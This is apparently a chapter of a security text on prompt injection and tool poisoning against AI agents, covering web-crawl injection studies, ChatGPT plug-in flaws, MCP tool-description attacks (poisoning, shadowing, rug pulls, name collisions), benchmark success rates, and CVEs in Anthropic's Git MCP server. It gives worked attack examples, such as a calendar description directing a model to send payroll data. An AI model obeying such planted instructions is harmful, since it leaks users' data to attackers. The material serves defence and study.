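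No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. The test results are consistent with this view and are one reason to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds.

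### Injections on the public web

Searches of the web give some idea of what attackers have done, rather than what tests show they could do. On 23 April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. The researchers searched it for typical injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place, and reviewed the remaining cases by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

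Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to add useful context to a summary, promote the website's business or keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were malicious attempts to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude, and most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

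For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Website operators had written 80.6% of these injections, and only 1.8% came from comments or other posts by visitors. The most common template in their full dataset, which also used two other sources, tells the model to return random numbers. This is a nuisance to automated readers but is not useful for theft.

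They then tested injections on 13 models. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the input kept the structure of the page, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* draws a stronger conclusion from Google's study and a similar one by Forcepoint, and some real attacks support it. In December 2025, a website used 24 injection techniques to get past AI systems that review advertisements, according to AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web*. TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM compromise, tried injections against coding assistants. Google has also linked a malicious settings file for a coding tool to a known threat actor, although the file worked through the code editor and may not have needed to fool a model.

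Another experiment shows that agents in real companies act on text from websites. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt to guide language models. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) describes researchers who found 8,265 such files, 120 of which pointed to software packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and offered harmless packages that reported back when they ran. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved. Nobody had planted an instruction in this case, but a criminal could have registered the same names.

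What is known about serious harm therefore fits the view that the threat is still mostly demonstrations. Injections are common enough to find on the web, but most are crude, and confirmed victims are rare. This is less reassuring than it seems, because searches for familiar phrases find careless attackers more easily than careful ones, and a successful attack may leave nothing unusual in the agent's answer. Neither web study could have found the newsletter in the office assistant's inbox, since Common Crawl doesn't include private email.

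## Attacks through plug-ins and tool descriptions

A stranger's email reaches the office assistant's model only if the assistant opens it. The calendar tool's description, written by the company that makes the tool, is in the context window before the employee types anything. An attacker who can write or alter a tool description can therefore get text to the model without relying on the assistant to come across it.

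### ChatGPT plug-ins

A plug-in is a third-party component that gives a model application new tools or data. OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT in March 2023, and Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) studied them in *LLM Platform Security*. Each plug-in had a manifest, a short file with its name, its login method and two descriptions, one for the user and one for the model. The manifest pointed to an API specification, which listed the requests that the plug-in's server accepted and described in plain English the data each one needed. The travel company Kayak, for example, told the model that it would estimate a flight's departure point if the user hadn't given one.

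When a user enabled a plug-in, OpenAI's software put the description written for the model and the list of requests into the context window. The model used this text to decide when to call the plug-in and what to send. The plug-in ran on its developer's server, so OpenAI could review the manifest but had no control over later changes to the code.

Some plug-ins also needed access to the user's account on another service, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. They usually got it through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to use their account on another without sharing their password. The user logs in to the second service and approves the request, that service issues a code, and whoever presents the code gets access.

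Iqbal and colleagues examined 268 plug-ins from OpenAI's store and a few later ones, and sorted the possible attacks by who could attack whom:

- Plug-ins and users. Two plug-ins for managing servers asked for access to users' machines, one of them by requesting a password or private key. Users can also attack a plug-in, for example by flooding its server with requests.
- Plug-ins and the platform. A plug-in's description can change how ChatGPT behaves. The platform could in turn keep a copy of the data that plug-ins return, or answer a request meant for a plug-in itself.
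- Plug-ins and other plug-ins. Twelve plug-ins were able to take over requests meant for another plug-in or service, and fourteen could take over a whole topic.

These counts are of plug-ins with a risky capability. The researchers didn't carry out any attacks or claim that the developers had bad intentions. Their most telling example was a harmless plug-in called AMZPRO, which helped people write product descriptions for Amazon and instructed ChatGPT to reply only in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered in English even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plug-in. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plug-in for any travel question, and ChatGPT did so without asking, although two other travel plug-ins were also enabled. OpenAI told the researchers that the issues posed no security risk to the platform.

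One plug-in could also affect what ChatGPT sent to another. If a user asked for a flight and a hotel, the flight plug-in's answer went into the conversation, and the model used it to write the request to the hotel plug-in. A malicious flight plug-in could therefore change the dates or trigger a request the user had never made. It didn't need access to the user's hotel account because ChatGPT, the confused deputy, already had it.

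In March 2024, the company Salt Security (2024) described three flaws in how plug-ins were linked to accounts, all of which attackers could exploit without manipulating the model.

1. ChatGPT installed a plug-in when it received an approval code, but, as a news report reposted by Vulners explains, it didn't check that the user had started the installation. An attacker could send someone a link with a code for the attacker's own plug-in, which might then receive whatever the victim typed.
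2. PluginLab, a toolkit for building plug-ins, issued login codes without properly checking who was asking. An attacker could request a code under another person's user ID and get into that person's GitHub repositories through a plug-in called AskTheCode. According to SecurityWeek, the victim didn't have to click on anything.
3. Several plug-ins didn't check the address to which a login code would go. If a user clicked on a manipulated link, the code went to the attacker.

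The companies fixed all three flaws, and Salt Security found no sign that criminals had used them. By then OpenAI was retiring plug-ins. In November 2023 it had introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that connect to outside services through "Actions". From 19 March 2024, users could no longer install plug-ins or start new conversations with them. Iqbal and colleagues note that Actions have a similar structure, so attacks through descriptions remained possible after plug-ins were replaced.

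### How MCP connects the calendar tool

Plug-ins worked only in ChatGPT. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets any application use the same tools. The application, here the office assistant, is called the host. Inside it, a component called a client handles the connection to each MCP server, such as the one the calendar company runs.

1. Connection. An administrator at the office enters the server's address in the assistant's settings. Until July 2026, the client and server then exchanged a handshake about the features that each supported. The current version has no handshake, and the client includes this information in every request. None of the calendar company's text has reached the model yet.
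2. Tool listing. The client asks which tools are available. The server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each one. The schema defines the parameters, such as the date and the guests, and each parameter can have its own description.
3. Copying. The host puts these definitions into the context window. Here the calendar company's text reaches the model for the first time, and no employee has asked for a meeting.
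4. Call. The employee asks for a call with the supplier, and the model produces a tool call with the name of the booking tool and values for its parameters. The client sends it to the server. At this step the text travels the other way, and the calendar company receives whatever the model has put into the parameters.
5. Result. The server books the meeting and returns a confirmation, which the host adds to the sequence. The calendar company's text reaches the model a second time, and it can contain malicious instructions just as an email can.

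If s is the system prompt, dᵢ the definition of tool i and q the employee's request, the starting sequence with n tools is

C₀ = s + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + q.

The calendar's definition can therefore influence a request unrelated to meetings. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that the protocol doesn't validate descriptions and that most monitoring systems never display them. The parameter descriptions inside the schema are equally unrestricted.

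MCP servers can also offer documents and ready-made prompts, which reach the model if the host loads them. The protocol's sampling feature lets a server request that the host's model complete text the server has written.

### Poisoned, shadowing, changed and colliding definitions

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming several attacks on tool descriptions, but other researchers have used the names inconsistently. Shen and colleagues give "name collision" and "shadowing" as an example of overlapping terms. The attacks are easier to tell apart by what the attacker changes.

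In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's name, description or parameter definitions. For example, a calendar plug-in's description might claim that company policy requires the model to attach the latest payroll figures to every booking. An employee using the plug-in sees a button labelled "Book meeting", not the description. The model reads the false policy, opens the payroll file with a different tool and sends the figures to the calendar company as the notes for the meeting.

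Shadowing is a form of tool poisoning in which one tool's description changes how the model uses someone else's tool. For example, a calendar tool's description might say that the mail tool must copy every message to a certain address. The mail tool is legitimate and its definition is unchanged, so inspecting it would reveal nothing. The calendar tool may never run, in which case the calendar server's log would contain no suspicious call.

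A server's owner can also change a harmless tool definition after the customer has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. AIR did the same with its agent skill, replacing the linked content after the skill had passed review.

In a name collision, the attacker offers a tool whose name matches or nearly matches a trusted tool's, and the model calls the wrong one. The attacker then receives the parameters and controls the result, without needing any hidden instructions. Iqbal and colleagues found two pairs of identical plug-ins from different developers in OpenAI's store, which would have confused human users as well. In a more commercial variant, a tool's description praises the tool so that the model prefers it, as Expedia's did.

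Poisoned tool descriptions have appeared outside laboratories. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of them in two public MCP directories, and OX Security's study of open-source components found more. Neither source shows how often they led to theft.

### The MCPTox test of 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox* to measure how often tool poisoning works. They took 353 real tools from 45 real MCP servers and used language models to write poisoned tools for them, which people then checked. The current text gives 1,348 test cases, while *The Model Context Problem*, a commentary on MCP security, repeats an earlier figure of 1,312. (The paper's own counts for its three kinds of attack add up to 1,497, so the exact number is uncertain.)

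In each case, the researchers put the poisoned definition into the system prompt beside the server's legitimate tools, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded its tool calls. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to do the harm. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure, because a new, unknown tool would have fewer permissions and attract more attention.

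On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The researchers tested 16 models in 20 settings, running four Qwen3 models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The success rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and lowest for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning (5.1%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. Such failures are weak evidence of safety, since the model may obey the next version of the instruction.

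The attacks worked best when they changed only a detail of the user's request. Altering a parameter, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded 46.7% of the time. Getting the agent to make an unrelated call before or instead of the requested one succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for the poisoned tool's function and 26.7% when they hadn't. A changed recipient is also harder for the employee to notice, because the assistant truthfully reports that it has sent the email.

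Injections written for tool results don't transfer well to tool descriptions. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks from InjecAgent, an older test, into descriptions, they succeeded 0.1% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for the team's own attacks. They suggest that a tool result is the newest text in the sequence, whereas a description is one of many static entries, so the model has no occasion to act on a command there. A good score on AgentDojo, which puts its injections into results, is therefore weak evidence of resistance to poisoned descriptions.

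### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, in which reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every size. Size had a less regular effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%. The pattern is weaker still across developers, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34.3% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 61.8%.

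*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) covers more of the process. It has 2,000 cases and 12 types of attack, which use tool names, descriptions, parameters and results, and it runs real tools and then checks what has changed on the computer. Five of its ten models show why the answer depends on the attack:

| Model | User tasks completed under attack | Success of instructions in descriptions | Success of all 12 attacks |
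|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 2.6% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 18.4% | 60.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.9% | 66.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 48.9% | 37.2% |

The evidence supports the claim well for instructions in descriptions, which Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 followed far more often than small models did. Zhang and colleagues also report that better models are more vulnerable over all 12 attacks, and the rank correlation between the table's second and last columns is about 0.75 across all ten models. Some of this pattern comes from the test's design, because an agent has to be good at calling tools to complete either the user's task or the attacker's.

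GPT-5 is the main exception. It completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, but attacks succeeded against it much less often. When a tool's result was disguised as a message from the user, GPT-5 followed its instructions in 0.3% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 91.8%. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded against GPT-5 far more often, in 48.9% of cases. This may be because MSB puts descriptions in the system prompt, and a model trained to rank its sources gives the system prompt much higher priority than tool results.

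Zhang and colleagues combine usefulness and security in one score by multiplying the share of completed tasks by the share of failed attacks. GPT-5 scored highest, with 0.843 × (1 − 0.372) ≈ 0.53. The score is convenient for comparing models, but a company that handles payroll data may want to give stolen files more weight relative to completed tasks than the score does.

The most successful attack in MSB used a parameter the tool didn't need, which models filled in 76.5% of the time. In one example, the parameter is the name of the language model. Many users wouldn't mind revealing that, so the figure probably overstates how often models would reveal a password.

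Newer tests do not support a general rule. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) found that tool poisoning succeeded in 25.1% of runs with GPT-4o and 25.0% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a newer group that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Five of its attacks depended on how the attacker worded a tool's description. One never worked on any model, and each of the other four had the same or a lower average success rate in the newer group. However, the success rate of one of those four rose from 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50% on Claude Opus 4.6.

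Two other attacks in that study only needed the malicious tool to be available, and they succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on the newer models. Reading tool descriptions more critically does little to protect a model when the descriptions contain nothing suspicious. More capable models seem more vulnerable to poisoning when developers haven't trained them against it, but such training can outweigh the effect. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it is unclear whether their resistance to instructions injected into emails and web pages extends to tool descriptions.

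All of these rates also come from attacks written in advance. A determined attacker would generate poisoned descriptions automatically, much as *MCP-ITP* (2026) does. The paper compares its generated descriptions with the handwritten ones in MCPTox, measuring how often they succeed and how often detectors catch them.

### The 847-scenario comparison

If a tool description can do this in any application, it's unclear how much of the problem comes from MCP itself. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran attacks on agents that used their tools through MCP and on agents that called equivalent functions directly. They used 847 scenarios, five servers and three models from 2024. They report these attack success rates:

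| Attack | Direct calls | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Attack spreading from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Attack through sampling | no equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot blame three features of the protocol. First, a server declares its own capabilities, and nothing verifies them. Second, a server can use sampling to send the model text in the role of the user, and the three host applications they examined did not show users when this happened. Third, the protocol defines no boundaries between servers, so a result from one can lead to a call to another.

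The doubling of the overall rate is hard to explain. If a host turns an MCP tool and a direct function into the same text, the model receives the same tokens for both. The researchers say they kept the tools, attacks and prompting the same, so either something else in the text or the number of servers sharing the context window must have differed. *Weighing the Envelope* cites two studies in which the software around a model made little difference to safety, one of which attributes just 0.5% of the variation to it. Those studies didn't compare MCP with direct calls, but they make a doubling surprising. The researchers' summary also puts the increase at 23–41%, while the gaps in their table run from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. Until someone repeats the experiment with current models, the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

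The three criticisms don't depend on that number. Sampling and the unverified capabilities are clearly the protocol's responsibility. The lack of boundaries is a broader problem. Plug-ins shared one conversation in 2023 without MCP, and any agent that puts all its tools into one sequence has the same problem.

Boundaries between servers also prevent agents from completing some tasks. Without them, agents in the experiment completed 94.2% of their tasks, and attacks between servers succeeded 61.3% of the time. Asking the user before data moved from one server to another cut the attack success rate to 31.7% and the task completion rate to 87.4%. Forbidding such transfers cut the rates to 8.7% and 61.8%, respectively. Under this strictest rule, for example, the office assistant couldn't find a supplier's address in the mail and put it into a calendar invitation.

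### WebMCP and Chrome's warning

WebMCP brings the same arrangement to the browser. A website describes its functions, such as a product search or a booking form, as tools for an agent in the visitor's browser, so the agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to press. An administrator has to connect an ordinary MCP server before its tool descriptions reach the model, but an agent using WebMCP may encounter new descriptions on any page it visits, often while the user is logged in to other sites.

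Google's Chrome team published two security guides for WebMCP in 2026. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, from Search Engine Journal, reports that the guides identify two main routes of attack. One is a malicious manifest, which is tool poisoning by a website. The other is contaminated output, which can come from a legitimate tool if it returns other people's reviews or comments. The guides state that these dangers also exist without WebMCP, and that no safety layer inside a model can guarantee protection.

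Chrome therefore recommends fixed rules outside the model. An agent's developer can limit the length of tool results, restrict which sites the agent may combine and require the user's confirmation before an action. Websites can also label their tools, for example as read-only or as returning untrusted content, and can restrict a tool to sites they trust. The labels help an honest shop protect its visitors from a malicious review, but they don't protect against a dishonest shop, which can mark a harmful tool as read-only. If an agent skips confirmation for every tool with that label, it can run the harmful tool without asking the user.

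### Pinned and signed definitions

A host can protect itself against changed definitions by pinning them. When the administrator approves the calendar tool, the host computes a cryptographic hash of everything the model will read:

h₀ = H(name + description + input schema).

The client computes the hash again whenever the server lists its tools, and stops using the tool if the result differs from h₀, the hash of the approved definition. This reliably catches a rug pull in the definition. It does not catch a description that was already malicious when the administrator approved it, or a change to the server's code or results that leaves the definition the same. Honest developers also improve their descriptions, and an administrator who has approved many harmless edits may approve a malicious one without reading it.

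A signature shows who wrote a definition and that nobody has altered it since. It helps against name collision, because the host can check that a booking tool comes from the calendar company. *The Model Context Problem* describes gateways, programs between the agent and its servers that compare each description with a known signature before the model sees it. Shen and colleagues recommend signed manifests and checking that no two tools share a name.

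AttestMCP, Maloyan and Namiot's proposed extension, gives each server a signed certificate listing its capabilities and authenticates every message. Companies such as Anthropic would issue the certificates. In the researchers' tests, AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added about 8 milliseconds per message. Signatures probably account for only part of the reduction. The success rate of attacks through retrieved content fell from 47.8% to 18.4%, although a legitimate server would sign a malicious web page too. AttestMCP also asks users to approve transfers between servers, which is a more likely cause of that drop.

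A certificate is only as trustworthy as the account used to obtain it. Under this proposal, developers of open-source servers would prove their identity through their account at a package registry. The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM had a stolen access token for such a registry. Maloyan and Namiot suggest revoking a compromised certificate within four hours in an emergency, which could have been too late for LiteLLM's users in March 2026.

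Shen and colleagues suggest removing commands from tool descriptions, but honest developers also write commands, such as telling the model to ask for a time zone before booking. Someone therefore still has to judge what each description says. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese company Tencent, use a language model to audit MCP servers, since no fixed rule can recognise every misleading description. The auditing model also reads the attacker's text, so they have to protect it against prompt injection.

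Automatic detection has had modest results so far. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier trained to recognise risky interactions with tools. On average, it reduced attack success from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%, and GPT-5's combined score got worse. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each tool call with the user's request before it runs. This would catch an unrequested look at the payroll file, and could catch a changed email recipient if the employee had named the right one.

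### The current MCP specification

Anthropic donated MCP in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. The lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), announced the current version, the largest revision so far, in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*. They write that MCP's main software kits now have close to half a billion downloads a month.

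The main change to the Model Context Protocol is that it no longer has sessions. Google, which helped design the change, explains in *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* that a client previously had to keep returning to the machine that stored its session, whereas any machine can now answer any request. The purpose was to serve more users, but some of the changes also affect tool definitions. According to a changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next, so an auditor and a customer should see the same list. A malicious server can break this rule, for instance by recognising the auditor's network address and sending it a different list, so the customer's host still has to check the definitions it receives.

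Hosts may now also store a tool list and reuse it, so they fetch new definitions less often. When the list expires, however, the host will accept whatever the server sends, so storing a list does not pin its definitions. The new version also tightens the authorisation rules, which establish who may use a server but not whether its tool descriptions are trustworthy. Soria Parra and Delimarsky do not list signed tool definitions among the main changes.

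The Agentic AI Foundation reported a proposal in the release candidate to deprecate sampling and have servers call a language model directly. A new policy requires at least 12 months between deprecation and removal, so hosts may have to handle sampling requests well into 2027.

One of the official extensions, MCP Apps, lets a server supply a small interactive page that the host displays. Its tools must declare their page templates in advance so that the host can review them before anything runs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hosts could review tool descriptions the same way, since these also arrive before the first call. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced in November that the specification will have two releases a year. Host developers can pin tool definitions without waiting for a new release, because the check runs entirely in the host.

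## Attacks through tool execution and permissions

The orchestrator runs the office assistant's tool calls with the employee's authority. If the model outputs a request to email a file, the mail server checks only whether the employee's account may send mail. The result is the same whether the employee asked for the email or a stranger planted the request in a newsletter.

### The confused deputy

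The assistant is then a confused deputy, because it uses the employee's authority for a stranger. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory. Engineers had therefore let the compiler write to that directory, which also held the company's billing file.

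Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy argues that no single piece of code was to blame. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Adding checks on file names didn't solve this, because someone would have to update them for every new sensitive file. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually contained 14 logical operators.

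His remedy is a capability, a reference to an object that also carries the permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for their own output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

Capabilities work less well for the office assistant. The compiler's two writes were separate lines of code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model produces every tool call from all the text in its context, and no separate line of code handles the part a stranger wrote. The orchestrator could still restrict a task to one calendar and one supplier's mail. But an employee who asks for a supplier's latest proposal may not know which mailbox folder it is in, so the assistant needs broad access to search for it.

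### Functions, permissions and confirmation

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, gives three causes for an agent being able to do too much: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An earlier edition, OWASP's *LLM08*, explains them with an assistant that only has to summarise a user's mail but has a plug-in that can also send it. A malicious email gets the assistant to send spam from the user's mailbox. Any of three changes would prevent this:

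- Functionality. The developer chooses a plug-in that can only read mail.
- Permissions. The plug-in logs in to the mail service with read-only access, so the service rejects any attempt to send.
- Autonomy. The assistant drafts messages, and the user reviews each one and presses "send".

A tool's functions, the actions it offers the model, are easy to confuse with its permissions, the actions other systems allow it to take. A mail plug-in with no "send" function can still have a login that allows sending, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the plug-in may be able to use that login.

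The office assistant can't be read-only, because employees want it to book calls and write to suppliers. If every email needs confirmation, an employee who approves forty routine ones a day will probably stop reading them. The company could instead require confirmation only for emails with attachments or new recipients, though an attacker might then use an address the employee has written to before.

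OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the assistant can send mail, which reduces the damage without preventing the attack. If the limit is r messages an hour and someone notices the problem after t hours, the attacker can send at most r·t messages. With a limit of 20 an hour and three hours to notice, that is 60 spam messages instead of thousands. The limit does little to stop data theft, because the attacker can send out the payroll file in a single message.

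The 2025 edition recommends that software check every request to another system against the company's security policy, a principle called complete mediation (OWASP). Companies don't always do this. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that in several tests, Mandiant staff got agents to retrieve information or carry out tasks that should have been off limits. In one case, the staff reached data that should have been accessible only from a corporate device.

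### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records the history of the files in a folder. Anthropic maintained an official MCP server for Git as an example for other developers. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the security company found in the server in 2025. All three are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

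- CVE-2025-68145, a missing path check. An administrator could start the server with a setting that restricted it to one repository. Every tool call also named a repository, and the server used that name without comparing it with the setting. The model could therefore work on any repository the server's account could reach.
- CVE-2025-68143, unrestricted creation of repositories. One tool could turn any folder into a repository, including a folder of login keys. Other Git tools could then read the folder's files into the context window.
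- CVE-2025-68144, a missing argument check. The tool for comparing versions passed the model's text straight to Git's command line. Git treats text that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one option writes the result to a file. An attacker could use it to overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer, in most cases with nothing.

These omissions would matter much less in an ordinary Git program, where a programmer types the path and a missing check gives them no access that their account doesn't already have. When a model supplies the path, the author of a malicious bug report may have chosen it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* points out that such an attacker needs no password and no access to the victim's system. The server supplies the access, as Tymshare's compiler did.

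The repairs are short. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), a public vulnerability record, the server now works out the real location of both the permitted repository and the requested path, and continues only if

real(requested path) lies inside real(permitted repository).

It has to compare real locations because a folder can contain a link to a location outside it, and a path through that link would look permitted. For the argument flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) says the server now rejects text that begins with a hyphen and checks that the rest refers to an actual version in the repository. Both checks are ordinary code, so they work even when an attacker has fully misled the model.

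The Git server became more dangerous when it ran beside Anthropic's filesystem server, which lets a model read and write files. Git allows a repository's settings to name a command that Git will run when someone adds a file. Neither server was enough to exploit this alone, because the Git server couldn't write those settings and the filesystem server couldn't run commands. With both installed, an injection could make the model create a repository, write the settings and add a file, which caused Git to run the attacker's command. Many coding tools can write files without a filesystem server, so the combination was common.

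Someone who reviewed each server separately could have missed this. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n servers, or 45 for ten servers, and some attacks may need three servers. Severity scores have the same limitation because each rates a single flaw. The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) gives the argument flaw 8.1 out of 10 on CVSS version 3 and 6.4 on version 4, but neither score measures what the flaw allowed when combined with other tools.

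Anthropic was slow to treat the flaws as serious. Cyata reported the unchecked paths on 24 June 2025, and the next day Anthropic classified the report as "informative", meaning it required no fix. Cyata then demonstrated that files could be overwritten and commands run. Anthropic accepted the report in September and published a fix on 17 December, almost six months after the first report. Cyata sells security software for agents, but the code changes confirm its findings. It describes a demonstration, not an attack on real users.

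### The dispute over MCP's local commands

An MCP server can run remotely or on the user's own machine. To start a local server, the host runs a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with the server through standard input and output (STDIO). OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a critical design flaw in MCP and says it is present in Anthropic's official libraries for every supported programming language.

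The libraries run whatever command they receive. If the command does something other than start an MCP server, such as deleting files, the library reports an error only after the command has run. This is harmless when an administrator wrote the command but serious when an outsider can write it, which OX Security found was possible in several products. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, let any visitor obtain a session token and add a local server, and 915 copies were reachable from the internet. In the code editor Windsurf, the agent could change the settings file, so a malicious website could get it to add a command, which then ran without further action by the user.

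OX reports more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download count is a poor measure of risk, because one company's automated systems may download the same library thousands of times, and most applications may never let an outsider edit their settings. OX provided better evidence by running commands on six companies' live services and by making reports that led to about ten CVE entries.

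Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post by the developer of a competing tool, quotes another reply, in which Anthropic said the design "does represent a secure default". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO.

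Anthropic holds that this function is meant to start programs, and that developers must check other people's text before passing it in. The makers of LangChain, a popular toolkit built on the same libraries, took the same position. Model Context Protocol's security policy adds that STDIO "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not limit what a program can reach. Starting a malicious local server is enough to let it run code.

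OX wants the check in the official libraries, since one change there would protect every application built on them. It argues that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find the problem. Its proposals include a list of permitted commands and a setting that developers would have to switch on before their application could run arbitrary commands.

Anthropic's point about permission applies to people editing settings on their own computers, but not to LangFlow, where the person who approves the change may be the attacker and the computer belongs to someone else. Even on a user's own machine, permission is meaningful only if the user can see what they are approving. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires hosts that offer one-click installation to display the full, exact command and wait for approval. According to OX, Windsurf changed the file without showing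 the user what would change.

Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, had followed Anthropic's advice by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got past this in one step because a permitted command could launch other commands. The flyingpenguin post concludes that filtering by developers doesn't work. The case is equally a problem for OX, because a list of permitted command names inside Anthropic's libraries would have had the same gap. OX's stricter proposal would close the gap by having developers write complete commands beforehand and letting users only choose among them.

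Anthropic is right that a library can't identify who wrote the text it receives, so the application's developer has to do the main check. But that is a poor reason to reject the required setting. It would have warned developers with little extra work, although some would have switched it on without thinking. For the office assistant, the administrator can write the full command for every local server and keep the settings file where neither employees nor the assistant can change it.

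### How access is delegated

A remote MCP server usually needs an access token, a string it accepts in place of a password, as proof that it may act for an employee. Model Context Protocol (2025) sets out how a host obtains this token through OAuth, which ChatGPT's plug-ins also used.

1. The office assistant's client contacts the calendar server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply names the authorisation server that issues tokens and, ideally, the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as "read calendar".
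2. The client sends the employee's browser to the authorisation server, with the list of scopes and the address of the calendar server.
3. The employee logs in and approves. The client receives a short-term code and exchanges it for a token. It also has to present a secret that it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. If a later action needs another scope, the server refuses again and names the missing scope, and the client asks the employee for more access.

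The calendar server should accept a request only if all three of these hold:

token's audience = calendar server, current time < expiry time, required scope ∈ granted scopes.

An access token's audience is the server that the authorisation server issued it for. The client handles the token, so the model never has to read it, and a prompt injection can't make the model reveal a token that isn't in its context window. The injection can still make the model use the access that the token provides.

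None of this applies to local servers. They take their credentials from the computer they run on, and the Git server had the file access of whoever started it. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, even for remote servers.

**Forwarded tokens.** Suppose the calendar server creates video links through a separate meeting service. It should have its own token for that service, but a careless developer might have it forward the employee's token instead. This works only if the meeting service accepts tokens issued for another server. If it does, an attacker who breaks into the calendar server can use every employee's token at the meeting service too. The meeting service's logs may also show the wrong identity, which makes the theft harder to investigate. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore forbids MCP servers from forwarding a client's token or accepting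 one issued for a different server.

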